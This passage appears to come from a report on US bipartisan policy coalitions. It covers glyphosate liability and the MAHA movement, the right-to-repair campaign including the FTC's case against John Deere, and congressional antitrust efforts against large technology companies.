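Many modified crops tolerate glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup, so people who disliked the crops often opposed the chemical too. In 2018 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an environmental lawyer and a Democrat, was on the legal team for a California groundskeeper who won a cancer lawsuit against Monsanto. Kennedy later ran for president as an independent, endorsed Trump in August 2024 and became his health secretary. His slogan, "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), became the name of a movement of people worried about food additives, chemicals and, often, vaccines.

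Vani Hari, a food blogger, made a similar political shift. She attended the 2012 Democratic convention as an Obama delegate and held up a sign that said "Label GMOs". By 2026 she was a MAHA leader lobbying Congress against pesticide companies, according to Kelleher's *In a MAHA win, House passes Farm Bill*. These careers show that some of the labeling campaign's leaders moved toward Trump, but it is harder to know how many of its voters did.

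More than 100,000 people have sued Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, claiming the company failed to warn them that glyphosate could cause cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has concluded since 1991 that it is unlikely to cause cancer when people follow the directions, and regulators in Canada, Japan and the European Union broadly agree, according to the National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026).

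In 2025 the industry won laws in North Dakota and Georgia that limited such lawsuits, and House Republicans added a provision with a similar aim to a spending bill. Congress dropped the provision in January 2026, but a version returned in the farm bill, which sets national agricultural policy. That version would have stopped states from requiring warnings beyond the EPA's and blocked lawsuits over warnings the EPA did not require. In February Trump signed an order to increase glyphosate production, which angered many of his MAHA supporters. Thomas Massie and Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat who owned an organic farm, introduced a bill to reverse the order.

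Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, threatened to bring down the farm bill unless the House voted on removing the protections. Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, replied that the protections concerned only "the label on the jug" and that different state labels would raise prices (Fox News' *House Republicans splinter over pesticide provision in farm bill*). On April 30 the House voted 280 to 142 to remove the protections. Among members who voted, all but six Democrats and about 35 percent of Republicans (73) supported the amendment. In 2015 only 5 percent of House Republicans had voted against preempting state food labels. The two bills dealt with different products, but Republicans had become much more willing to oppose the farm and chemical industries on labeling.

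Andy Biggs, the Arizona Republican who sponsored the 2024 warrant amendment, shows how far some of them had moved. In 2017 he threatened to cut federal funding for the World Health Organization's cancer agency over its finding on glyphosate. In 2026, while running for governor and courting MAHA voters, he missed the House vote but said he would have supported Luna, according to Phoenix New Times' *David Schweikert votes to shield pesticide makers from lawsuits*.

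The victory lost much of its value within two months. On June 25 the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 for Monsanto against John Durnell, a Missouri man who had won $1.25 million from a jury. The Trump administration had supported the company. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that federal pesticide law prevents states from requiring warnings that the EPA doesn't require, even through a jury's verdict (KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man* (2026)). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal, dissented, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, joined her.

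The coalition had persuaded the House not to pass a legal shield, but the Court then found one in existing law, so the coalition needed a new law to remove it. *Supreme Court Roundup ruling re-ups MAHA midterms threats* (Borst and King, 2026) reported that MAHA activists threatened to punish Republicans in the midterm elections. In August, Senate Republicans still voted down a farm bill amendment to protect the right to sue, according to SEJ's *Senate Republicans Vote Down Farm Bill Amendment On Pesticide Liability* (2026).

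After the Democrats' victories in November, more than 170 groups asked the party's leaders in Congress to remove other pesticide provisions from the farm bill, which the full Senate had not yet passed. Consumer Reports and the Environmental Working Group, which had run its own committee for Washington's labeling initiative, are preparing for September 2027, when a pesticide law expires. They want Congress to amend the law to include cancer warnings and a right to sue, according to The Defender's *Groups Launch Pesticide ‘Bill of Rights’*. The Defender is published by Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy used to lead.

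## The right to repair

The right-to-repair campaign wants manufacturers to give owners and independent mechanics the parts, manuals and software they need to fix products. Like the food-labeling campaign, it has won mainly at the state level. Its first big victory came in Massachusetts in 2012. Since then, left and right have kept making much the same demand through three changes of party in the White House.

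### How manufacturers control repairs

Suppose an electronic part in the emissions system of a John Deere tractor fails during harvest. The tractor's computer records a fault code and can reduce the engine's power, a state farmers call limp mode. The farmer may be able to bolt on a replacement, but someone still has to use software to clear the code, "pair" the new part with the tractor and restore full power. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, only Deere makes software that can do every electronic repair on its machines. Deere used to give the full version only to its authorized dealers, so farmers had to wait for a dealer.

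Unlike farmers and independent mechanics, dealers could also search a database of known faults and send hard problems to Deere's engineers, as the National Agricultural Law Center explains.

Phone makers match parts to devices in a similar way. iFixit, which publishes repair guides and sells parts, told the FTC that replacing an iPhone's screen with a genuine one from an identical phone disabled True Tone, a feature that adjusts the display's colors to the light in the room. The new screen still worked.

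Copyright law protects these software locks. A farmer owns the tractor but only has a license to use the software in it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids breaking a digital lock on copyrighted software, even to make a repair. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions and has done so for tractors, phones and home appliances. But these exemptions only cover breaking the lock, so a company that sells a tool for doing it may still be breaking the law.

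### Who wants the right to repair

Farmers want to avoid delays and dealers' prices, and independent mechanics want the work. Hobbyists like to take things apart. Environmental groups want people to throw away fewer devices, and consumer groups want cheaper repairs. Many conservatives argue from property rights that a manufacturer shouldn't control a machine after somebody has bought it. At the FTC's 2019 workshop on repair, one panel included David Osmek, a Republican state senator from Minnesota, and Chris Pearson, a state senator from Vermont's Progressive Party, who had both sponsored repair bills.

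The campaign also has Yandle's "bootleggers", because repair shops and parts retailers profit from its success. They are open about this, and many are small businesses that legislators of both parties like to help.

In January 2023 the American Farm Bureau Federation, a large farm group, signed an agreement with Deere in which it promised not to support repair legislation. In return, Deere promised farmers and independent shops better access to its tools and manuals. The agreement set no penalties if Deere fell short, so it was weaker than the laws other farmers wanted. The campaign continued because the rival National Farmers Union and its state branches kept pressing for laws. In a 2026 press release quoted by News From The States, the president of the Montana Farmers Union said the Farmers Union had been working on the issue for more than a decade.

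### The manufacturers' objections

According to Grist, industry lobbyists have argued at one state hearing after another that independent repair is dangerous, exposes devices to hackers and infringes intellectual property. The FTC's four commissioners, two from each party, voted unanimously to send Congress a 2021 report that examined these arguments.

The safety argument against independent repair is mostly about lithium batteries, which can catch fire if someone punctures them or fits the wrong kind. When the FTC asked manufacturers for data on injuries from independent repairs, they gave it only one incident, a phone that overheated on an Australian flight in 2011, probably because an unauthorized repairer had left a screw in the battery compartment. The FTC also pointed out that manufacturers add to the danger by gluing batteries in place and withholding manuals. Independent mechanics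 already work safely on cars, which contain gasoline and battery acid.

Microsoft warned that a repairer could see a customer's photos, passwords and financial records, or disable the hardware that protects them. The FTC found no evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorized ones to misuse customers' data. It thought manufacturers could share diagnostic software and security updates with both kinds of shop.

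Manufacturers also said repair laws would force them to reveal trade secrets. The FTC replied that the model bill exempts trade secrets, and that information a company already gives its dealers may not be secret enough to qualify. The two Republican commissioners, Christine Wilson and Noah Phillips, cautioned that it was hard to fully weigh the costs and benefits without analyzing manufacturers' intellectual property rights.

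The report's best-known conclusion, as the FTC summarized it, was that there was "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. However, most responses to the FTC's request for research were comments rather than studies. The report is good evidence that manufacturers had failed to prove their case, but it doesn't show that independent repairs are as safe as authorized ones.

### Laws in eight states

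| State and year | Products | Legislature | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2012 | Cars | Democratic | Ballot measure, about 86% in favor |
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Cars' wireless data | Democratic | Ballot measure, about 75% in favor |
| New York, 2022 | Electronics | Democratic | Senate 59–4, Assembly 145–1 |
| Colorado, 2023 | Farm equipment | Democratic | Passed mainly with Democratic votes |
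| Minnesota, 2023 | Electronics and appliances | Democratic | Passed as part of a larger bill |
| California, 2023 | Electronics and appliances | Democratic | Senate 38–0, Assembly also unanimous |
| Oregon, 2024 | Electronics and appliances | Democratic | Senate 25–5, House 42–13 |
| Washington, 2025 | Electronics | Democratic | House 94–1, Senate 48–1 |
| Texas, 2025 | Electronics | Republican | House 126–0, Senate 31–0 |

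The 2012 Massachusetts measure required carmakers to sell independent shops the same diagnostic tools and information they gave dealers. In 2014 carmakers agreed to follow similar terms nationwide because they didn't want a different rule in each state. Food companies later adopted Vermont's labels everywhere for much the same reason.

The first law largely left out repair data that newer cars could send wirelessly to the manufacturer, so supporters put a second measure on the ballot in 2020. Carmakers paid for advertisements warning that stalkers could use the data to find people. Similar advertising had defeated the labeling campaigns, but AutoZone and other parts retailers helped repair supporters roughly match the carmakers' spending of about $25 million. The carmakers then sued, and a federal judge didn't rule for the state until February 2025.

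New York's law lost much of its force after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2022 only after legislators agreed to changes that technology companies had sought. The final law excludes products sold only to businesses or governments and products first sold before July 2023. Manufacturers don't have to help repairers get past security locks. If they consider a replacement component risky to install, they can supply a whole assembly instead, which can make the repair too expensive to be worthwhile.

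Minnesota exempted farm equipment and game consoles from its law. California's law doesn't cover tractors or consoles either, but it requires manufacturers of products that cost $100 or more to supply parts and manuals for seven years.

As of May 2021, Apple had lobbied aggressively against state repair bills and none had passed, according to AppleInsider's *FTC concludes manufacturer repair restrictions harm consumers*, but in August 2023 Apple endorsed California's bill. The state Senate had already approved the bill unanimously, but it still had to get through the Assembly's appropriations committee. California's appropriations committees often kill bills without a recorded vote, and an earlier version had died in the Senate's in 2022. Apple's endorsement made it harder for other companies to claim that the bill would ruin their products. That October, Apple promised to follow California's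 rules nationwide.

Apple had its own conditions, including that the law not force it to turn off anti-theft features. California also left manufacturers free to pair parts with devices. When Oregon considered banning most uses of parts pairing in 2024, Apple testified against the bill, though Google supported it. Oregon passed the ban for devices made from 2025 on, and Colorado also adopted similar limits in 2024. Apple seems to have been more willing to accept a duty to sell parts than a limit on how it designs its phones.

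Texas is the only one of the eight states where Republicans controlled the legislature. Republicans elsewhere have often voted for repair bills that Democratic leaders brought to the floor, but Republican leaders have seldom brought up repair bills of their own. In Colorado, most Republicans voted against the tractor law, even though many of the farmers who wanted it lived in their districts.

### The FTC and John Deere

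The FTC has worked on repair under both parties. It held its workshop during Donald Trump's first term. In July 2021 President Biden urged it to limit repair restrictions (Troutman Pepper, 2021), and less than two weeks later its commissioners voted unanimously to step up enforcement. That policy was still in effect five years later, according to Mondaq's *Right To Repair* (2026). The FTC also testified in favor of repair bills in California and Colorado (Mondaq, *Right To Repair Alert*).

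On January 15, 2025, five days before Trump returned to office, the FTC and two states sued Deere for monopolizing repairs of its farm equipment. Three more states joined the next month. The two Republican commissioners voted against suing. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, wrote of the "stench of partisan motivation" and said the suit had disrupted settlement talks. Deere called the case baseless and argued that it couldn't monopolize repair services because its dealers provide them, according to KERO's *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. A federal judge let the case go ahead.

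After Trump made him chairman, Ferguson could have dropped the case, but the FTC announced a settlement on July 8, 2026. The commission then had only two members, both Republicans, and the five states in the case all had Democratic attorneys general.

The settlement requires Deere to give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources its dealers have for ten years. They will be able to clear fault codes, pair new parts and get a tractor out of limp mode. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) stresses that Deere must consider what farmers can afford when it sets prices, so it can't charge more for the tools than anyone will pay. Most of the tools were due immediately, and the rest, including the ability to reprogram a machine without an internet connection, by December 31, 2026. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

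Deere admitted no wrongdoing and will pay the states $1 million for their costs. Stempel's *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions* (2026) reports that Deere had separately agreed in April to pay $99 million to settle a class action. The FTC settlement still lets Deere keep a new tool from farmers until more than half of its dealer locations have it. But it is much stronger than the Farm Bureau's agreement, because Deere has to file regular compliance reports and a court can hold it in contempt or extend the order if it breaks the terms.

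Judge Iain Johnston still had to approve the settlement, and in late July the FTC listed the case as pending. Deere agreed in the order, which the Minnesota Attorney General published, to comply while it waited for Johnston's signature. A separate lawsuit over Deere's construction and forestry machines continued. In September the other Republican commissioner, Mark Meador, praised the FTC's progress on repair in remarks to the National Farmers Union, according to Mathur-Ashton's *FTC's Meador Touts Right-To-Repair Progress After Deere Case* (2026).

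### Failures in Congress

Repair bills in Congress have attracted unlikely partners but made little progress. In 2022 Mondaire Jones, a progressive Democrat from New York, and Victoria Spartz, a conservative Republican from Indiana, proposed a permanent right to break digital locks for repairs. The House never voted on it. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to open up cars' wireless repair data. It had not become law by the end of that year.

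The campaign came closer with military equipment. Defense contractors often keep the manuals and technical data for what they sell, so soldiers have to wait for a contractor to make repairs they could do themselves. In July 2025, Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, introduced a bill to make contractors share this information on fair terms. Both chambers put repair provisions in their versions of the annual defense bill, and the Trump administration supported the idea. Contractors lobbied against the provisions, and in December negotiators removed them from the final bill. Afterward the Army's under secretary said the Army's next request would have to be "very narrow" (Defense Daily, *Army Taking ‘More Refined’ Approach On Push For Right To Repair Reforms*).

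In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted a broad amendment from Maggie Goodlander, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. It would give the Pentagon "government-purpose rights" to technical data and software under future contracts, unless a contractor could justify tighter limits. The Pentagon could then use the data itself or share it with another company doing government work, but that company couldn't use it commercially. Harrigan said the change would free the military from "contractor monopolies," according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

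Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the committee, opposed the amendment. He predicted that some companies would stop selling to the Pentagon to protect their designs and others would raise their prices. His own draft offered mediation when the Pentagon and a contractor disagreed about data. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called that version "a loophole with a help desk" and said the Pentagon would pay a fair price for the data. The committee sided with Goodlander and Harrigan by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted (Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026)).

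The Senate Armed Services Committee also put repair reform in its fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, which it approved 18 to 9 (Defense Daily's *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right to Repair’ Reform*). In July the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems (Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues*, 2026).

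Both chambers' bills therefore contained repair provisions for a second year, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that autumn that Rogers doubted major reforms would survive the final negotiations. Defense Daily's *Warren And Sheehy Renew Call for "Right to Repair" In NDAA* describes a new joint letter from the two senators. If the negotiators remove the provisions again, supporters can make another attempt in January under new committee chairmen. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) identifies Adam Smith and Jack Reed as the Democrats in line for those posts.

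### Why the coalition has held

Supporters often point out that broken tractors and phones cost people money in every district. That probably explains why farmers and mechanics keep campaigning, but it doesn't guarantee legislators' votes. Most Republican legislators in Colorado opposed the tractor law even though farmers were asking for it. Net neutrality also divided the parties, although every district had internet customers.

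Low public attention can't be enough to keep an issue bipartisan either. Few people had heard of net neutrality in 2006, and nearly all House Republicans voted against it anyway.

Presidents have also taken positions on the issue. Biden endorsed the right to repair in 2021, and Lee's research on the Senate suggests that this should have given Republicans a reason to oppose it. But the FTC's Republican commissioners voted for the new policy the same month, and large majorities of Republican legislators in New York, California and Texas later voted for repair laws. Trump's administration then supported military repair and settled the Deere case on terms that Biden's appointees might well have accepted. Biden's directive was a small part of a long executive order, though, and most voters probably never heard of it, so a president who campaigned on repair might still divide the parties.

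The state victories have clearly helped the coalition last, because they led Apple to change its position and gave campaigners results while Congress did nothing. The military campaign partly tests whether the coalition can last without such victories, since no state can legislate how the Pentagon buys weapons. Warren and Sheehy were still working together a year after their effort failed in 2025, but one year under one president is limited evidence.

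Agreement on the remedy is a better-supported explanation. An environmentalist who wants less waste and a rancher who resents Deere's control over a tractor need the same manual and software. The Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street both hated the bank bailouts but wanted different remedies. Net neutrality's supporters agreed on a remedy until their main demand became utility regulation, which gave a federal agency continuing power over an industry. Repair supporters have mostly kept to one demand, that manufacturers offer everyone what they already give their dealers. Conservatives can defend that demand as a property right.

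But repair supporters also had the state victories and the backing of local businesses during the same years, so it's hard to say how much the shared remedy contributed. The Farm Bureau also wanted farmers to have the tools, but it gave up on legislation when Deere offered a voluntary agreement.

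## Antitrust legislation against the largest technology companies

In October 2020 Ken Buck, a conservative Republican congressman from Colorado, called many of the findings in a Democratic report on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google "undeniable". The Democrats wanted to split up the companies' businesses, but Buck did not. Critics of the largest technology companies have agreed more about what the companies do wrong than about how to stop it, whereas supporters of the right to repair have mostly agreed on a remedy. Members of both parties have kept pressing for new laws through two changes of party in the White House, but neither of their two main bills has had a floor vote in the House or Senate.

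### The House investigation

The House antitrust subcommittee began its investigation in June 2019 under David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat. It reviewed about 1.3 million documents and questioned the four chief executives. In a 450-page report, the Democratic staff concluded that each company controlled a gateway other businesses needed and used that control to favor itself.

Their strongest recommendation was structural separation, which would stop a company that runs a dominant marketplace from competing with the businesses that depend on it. Amazon, for example, might have had to spin off its own brands. Progressive groups liked the idea, and Public Citizen's *Congress' Big Tech Monopoly Report Is a Victory for Consumers* singled it out for praise.

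Buck responded with a report, *The Third Way* (Buck 2020). Three other Republicans signed it, including Andy Biggs, who later sponsored the warrant amendment on surveillance. They agreed that the antitrust agencies needed more money, that it should be easier for the government to block mergers, and that people should be able to move their data between platforms. But Buck preferred "the scalpel of antitrust, rather than the chainsaw of regulation." He and the other signers rejected a "Glass-Steagall" for technology companies, named after the law that once split up the banks, and a rule of equal treatment modeled on President Obama's net neutrality policy.

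Buck also complained that the Democrats had ignored censorship. He accused the companies of suppressing conservative news outlets, politicians and charities, and argued that they could do so only because they faced too little competition.

Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, cared more about censorship than competition. According to BloombergQuint's *House Antitrust Panel Members Share Some Concerns on Big Tech*, he had encouraged other Republicans not to join Cicilline's report. He released a separate report on bias against conservatives. Axios' *GOP lawmakers push counter-proposals to tech antitrust report* (2020) describes his proposed remedy of weakening Section 230, the law that gives online companies wide freedom to moderate users' posts without being liable for them. Republicans had therefore divided over the remedy before anyone introduced a bill.

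### What the two main bills would have changed

About 2.3 million independent sellers used Amazon's marketplace in 2020, and according to Buck's report, about 850,000 of them had no other source of income. Suppose one of them sells a popular phone stand. Amazon can see how many the seller ships each week and at what price. It can use those figures to design its own version, then list that version first when customers search.

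The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred Amazon from using the seller's private data this way and from unfairly ranking its own stand higher. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, announced the Senate version in October 2021. It covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users, or 100,000 business users, whose owners had annual US sales or a market value above $550 billion.

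Existing law forbids some of this conduct, but violations are hard to prove. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, the government generally has to show that a company has market power, that its conduct harms competition, and that the harm outweighs any benefits. Klobuchar and Grassley's bill replaced the market power requirement with a test of size. It also presumed that several practices were harmful unless the company could justify them.

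The Open App Markets Act dealt only with phones. Apple charged Spotify a 30 percent fee on subscriptions bought through Spotify's iPhone app. Spotify passed the fee on to these customers, who paid $12.99 a month, while Apple's own music service cost $9.99. The bill would have let Spotify take payment directly. It would also have required Apple and Google to let people install apps and app stores from other sources, according to Carpenter's *Will Congress' app competition bill really change the game?* (2022).

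Apple argued that opening its phones would expose users to fraud and malware. Opponents of the broader bill said it would ban things people liked, such as the map in Google's search results or Amazon's cheap store-brand goods. The bills would have let companies defend steps that protected safety and privacy, but only by proving in court that those steps were necessary.

### Large majorities in committee

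| Date | Body | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | House committee | Make platforms give up conflicting businesses | 21–20 |
| June 2021 | House committee | Stop platforms from favoring their own products | 24–20 |
| June 2021 | House committee | Raise fees on large mergers | 29–12 |
| June 2021 | House committee | Keep states' antitrust suits in the courts they choose | 34–7 |
| January 2022 | Senate committee | American Innovation and Choice Online Act | 16–6 |
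| February 2022 | Senate committee | Open App Markets Act | 20–2 |
| September 2022 | Full House | Merger fees and state lawsuits, combined | 242–184 |

The milder proposals had the widest support in the House committee. Pramila Jayapal's bill to separate businesses passed the committee by one vote.

Five Republicans voted for the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in the Senate Judiciary Committee: Grassley, Lindsey Graham, Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy (CNBC, *Senate committee votes to advance major tech antitrust bill*, 2022). Mike Lee, who often works with Democrats on surveillance, opposed it. So the members who break with their party's leaders on one issue may not be the ones who break with them on another.

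The app-store bill did better partly because it was narrower, as Brookings' *The Open App Markets bill moves out of the Senate Judiciary Committee* suggested at the time. It also helped that each side sympathized with companies the app stores had hurt. Progressives could point to small developers who paid Apple's fees, and conservatives to Parler, a social network popular on the right, which Apple and Google removed from their app stores in January 2021 after the attack on the Capitol. The American Principles Project's *Senate Committee Votes to Advance Big Tech Antitrust Bill* (2022) mentions Parler as a reason to support the bill.

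The companies lobbied hard against the bills. Cruz said that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had spent about 40 minutes on the phone with him before the January vote, but Cruz still voted yes. That September, Bloomberg reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta (formerly Facebook) and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since the start of 2021. Disclosure forms don't show how much of that concerned these bills. The industry also spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising, far more than the bills' supporters did, even though the supporters included businesses that stood to gain, such as Yelp and Spotify.

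### Why the Senate never voted

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, never scheduled a vote on either bill. He told donors in July 2022 that the broader bill lacked 60 votes, Bloomberg reported, while Klobuchar insisted that it had them. The Senate had 50 Democrats, so the bill needed at least ten Republican votes, and fewer than ten Republicans had publicly sponsored it or voted for it in committee. Several Democrats in close races were also reluctant to vote on it before the midterm elections. Supporters thought that undecided senators would vote yes if Schumer forced them to choose in public, but without a vote we can't know whether he or they were right.

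Objections from California Democrats made the bills harder to pass but probably did not decide the outcome. Dianne Feinstein complained that the Senate bill singled out a few companies, most of them from her state, but both California senators voted to send it to the floor, as an opponent of the bill acknowledged in CCIA's *Media Reports Highlight Controversial Senate Committee Vote on S. 2992* (2022). In the House, Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was among the Democrats who opposed the bills, but they still passed committee.

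Jordan and Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, also opposed the main bills, arguing that they would give the Biden administration more power and do nothing about censorship. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2022, so Republican leaders couldn't keep a bill off the floor, but they could make it harder to find the last few Republican votes in the Senate.

### The dispute over removing speech

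Supporters of the broader bill also disagreed about what one provision would do. The provision barred a platform from discriminating among similar businesses when enforcing its terms of service, if that materially harmed competition. Those terms include the platform's rules on hate speech and false health information.

Suppose an app store removes a conservative social network for failing to control violent threats, but keeps a larger network that also contains such threats. Under the bill, the smaller company could ask a state attorney general to sue the store for treating similar businesses differently. Cruz saw protecting businesses that suffered for their views as a reason to vote for the bill. Progressives feared such lawsuits because Republican attorneys general in states such as Texas were already trying to stop platforms from removing conservative posts.

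In June 2022 four Democratic senators, Brian Schatz, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Tammy Baldwin, asked Klobuchar to state in the bill that it would not affect content moderation. She and other sponsors replied that the bill was already neutral, since a company would lose a case only if its conduct harmed competition. They were probably right that most disputes over deleted posts would not meet that standard. But the bill needed votes from both parties to reach 60, and adding the sentence could have lost Republicans who hoped the bill would restrain moderation, while leaving it out risked losing Democrats.

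Left and right supported the same text, unlike in an ends-against-the-middle vote, but they expected it to have different effects. Vague wording let them avoid that disagreement until the bill neared a vote. Agreement on a bill's wording is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that its supporters want the same remedy.

The dispute over content moderation only partly explains why neither bill passed. It was a smaller problem for the app-store bill, which had won 20 of 22 committee votes, but Schumer didn't bring that bill to the floor either. Attempts to add the two bills to year-end legislation also failed. The companies' lobbying and Schumer's doubts about using scarce floor time are a better explanation because they affected both bills. The dispute over speech gave wavering Democrats another reason to hesitate about the broader bill.

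### What passed at the end of 2022

In September 2022 the House passed a package that combined two of the mildest bills from 2021, on merger fees and state antitrust lawsuits, with a rule requiring merging companies to disclose foreign subsidies. Thirty-nine Republicans voted for it and 16 Democrats voted against it. Buck had sponsored the bill on state lawsuits, but Jordan urged Republicans to vote no because the merger fees would help fund Biden's antitrust agencies.

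Congress added the package to the must-pass spending bill that Biden signed on December 29. The Senate passed that bill 68 to 29 with 18 Republican votes, and the House passed it 225 to 201 with nine. Because the bill also contained $1.7 trillion of spending, the September vote is a better measure of support for antitrust.

The new law raised the top fee for reviewing a merger from $280,000 to $2.25 million and lowered the fee for small deals. It also let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts where they filed them. Texas soon used this provision to move its lawsuit over Google's advertising business back from New York. The law didn't stop platforms from favoring their own products. Still, the package wasn't really a weaker substitute, because the coalition had wanted these measures from the beginning and the industry hadn't proposed them.

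Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, and Jordan became chairman of the Judiciary Committee. Buck had been the senior Republican on the antitrust subcommittee, but Jordan made Thomas Massie its chairman, who had opposed the main bills in 2021. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Buck and Cicilline formed a caucus to keep working on the issue. Cicilline left Congress later that year, and Buck left in March 2024. Klobuchar and Grassley reintroduced their bill in 2023, but the Senate Judiciary Committee never took it up.

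### Lawsuits that outlasted three administrations

The antitrust agencies had more success than Congress. They could sue under existing laws, and a new administration could stop a pending case only by deciding to drop it.

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, under Donald Trump, for paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Biden administration took the case to trial in 2023. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Biden's officials then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Trump's officials repeated the request after they took over.

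In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He thought AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition. Both sides appealed.

Biden's Justice Department also sued Google over the technology that websites use to sell advertising. Trump's Justice Department took over the case, and another judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had broken the law.

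The FTC, however, lost its case against Meta at trial. It had sued in December 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Joseph Simons, the Republican chairman, voted with the two Democrats to sue, and the other two Republicans voted against. A judge dismissed the first complaint, and the FTC filed a stronger one under Biden. Trump's appointees took it to trial in April 2025, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lobbied the White House for a settlement. That November Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because the company now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed.

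Opponents of new legislation say these cases prove that Congress doesn't need to act. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) argues that the government's victories over Google "undercut the claim that regulators lack adequate tools". But the search lawsuit took nearly five years to produce an order requiring Google to change its conduct. The Meta case is harder for either side to use, because it may show either that the market had become competitive without government intervention or that a case can take so long that a company's past conduct no longer matters.

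### Conservatives for Lina Khan, and Gail Slater's departure

Lina Khan, a law professor who had worked on Cicilline's investigation, led the FTC under Biden. She was one of the country's best-known advocates of stricter antitrust enforcement. The Senate confirmed her in June 2021 by 69 to 28, with 21 Republicans in favor. Her conservative admirers included Hawley and Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican who had signed Buck's report. In February 2024 JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, said she was one of the few people in the Biden administration doing a good job.

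Most Republican leaders disagreed. Jordan investigated Khan's management of the FTC, and business groups fought her rules and merger challenges. Trump replaced her as chair with Andrew Ferguson in January 2025. But Ferguson kept the strict merger guidelines she had helped write, and he opened an inquiry into whether technology companies had censored their users.

Trump chose Gail Slater, who had advised Vance on economic policy, to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, and the Senate confirmed her 78 to 19. In her first major speech, as summarized by the law firm Proskauer, she argued that strong antitrust enforcement has conservative roots and presented the division as an opponent of "Goliaths".

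Slater's superiors were more willing to make deals. In June 2025, shortly before trial, the department settled a case against a merger between two makers of networking equipment, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper. It fired two of her deputies the next month. One of them later said publicly that well-connected lobbyists had influenced the settlement.

On February 12, 2026, the administration forced Slater out. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) attributed her removal to losing a series of disputes to senior officials who wanted lighter regulation, the latest over settlement talks with the ticketing company Live Nation. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* cited people familiar with the matter who said the White House had asked for her resignation.

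CBS News reported that Slater had also angered Pam Bondi, the attorney general, by traveling to a conference in Paris without following department rules. Slater had previously worked for Vice President Vance, who knew about the tensions, according to CBS's sources, but that connection did not save her job. Elizabeth Warren condemned the dismissal and said it looked like corruption.

Slater did not lose her job over the Google cases, which the department kept pursuing. Her dismissal shows the risk of relying on enforcement, since a president can dismiss an official without a vote in Congress. The conservatives who favored antitrust had won important appointments, but they did not control the administration.

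### The revived bills

Klobuchar and Grassley introduced a new version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act on June 10, 2026. It covers platforms that reach 34 percent of American users over 12 and whose owners average at least $175 billion in annual revenue. Reason says this would include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The bill's supporters still come from both left and right. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices* lists endorsements from the Teamsters union and Public Citizen, as well as from Citizens for Renewing America and the Article III Project, two groups allied with Trump. Yelp and DuckDuckGo, which compete with Google, also endorsed it. But Grassley and Hawley are now its only Republican sponsors in the Senate, where Graham was also an original sponsor in 2021.

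The sponsors have tried to settle the argument about speech. Their summary says the bill would not authorize federal or state officials to dictate "content outcomes". The bill would still forbid platforms from enforcing their terms unfairly in ways that harm competition, and Grassley mentioned censorship before favoritism in his statement of support. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the changes to the bill, though its competition lawyer wrote that the new text needed a fresh review to make sure it was clear and workable (Slover, 2026).

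Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, reintroduced the app-store bill in 2025. More than 30 organizations and individuals wrote to the committee to oppose it. Apple called it "European-style regulation" (MacRumors, *Apple Criticizes U.S. Antitrust Bill That Targets the App Store*, 2026). In July 2026, Klobuchar and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a separate bill on dominant search engines (Mathur-Ashton, *Bipartisan Bill Targets Google's Search Dominance*, 2026).

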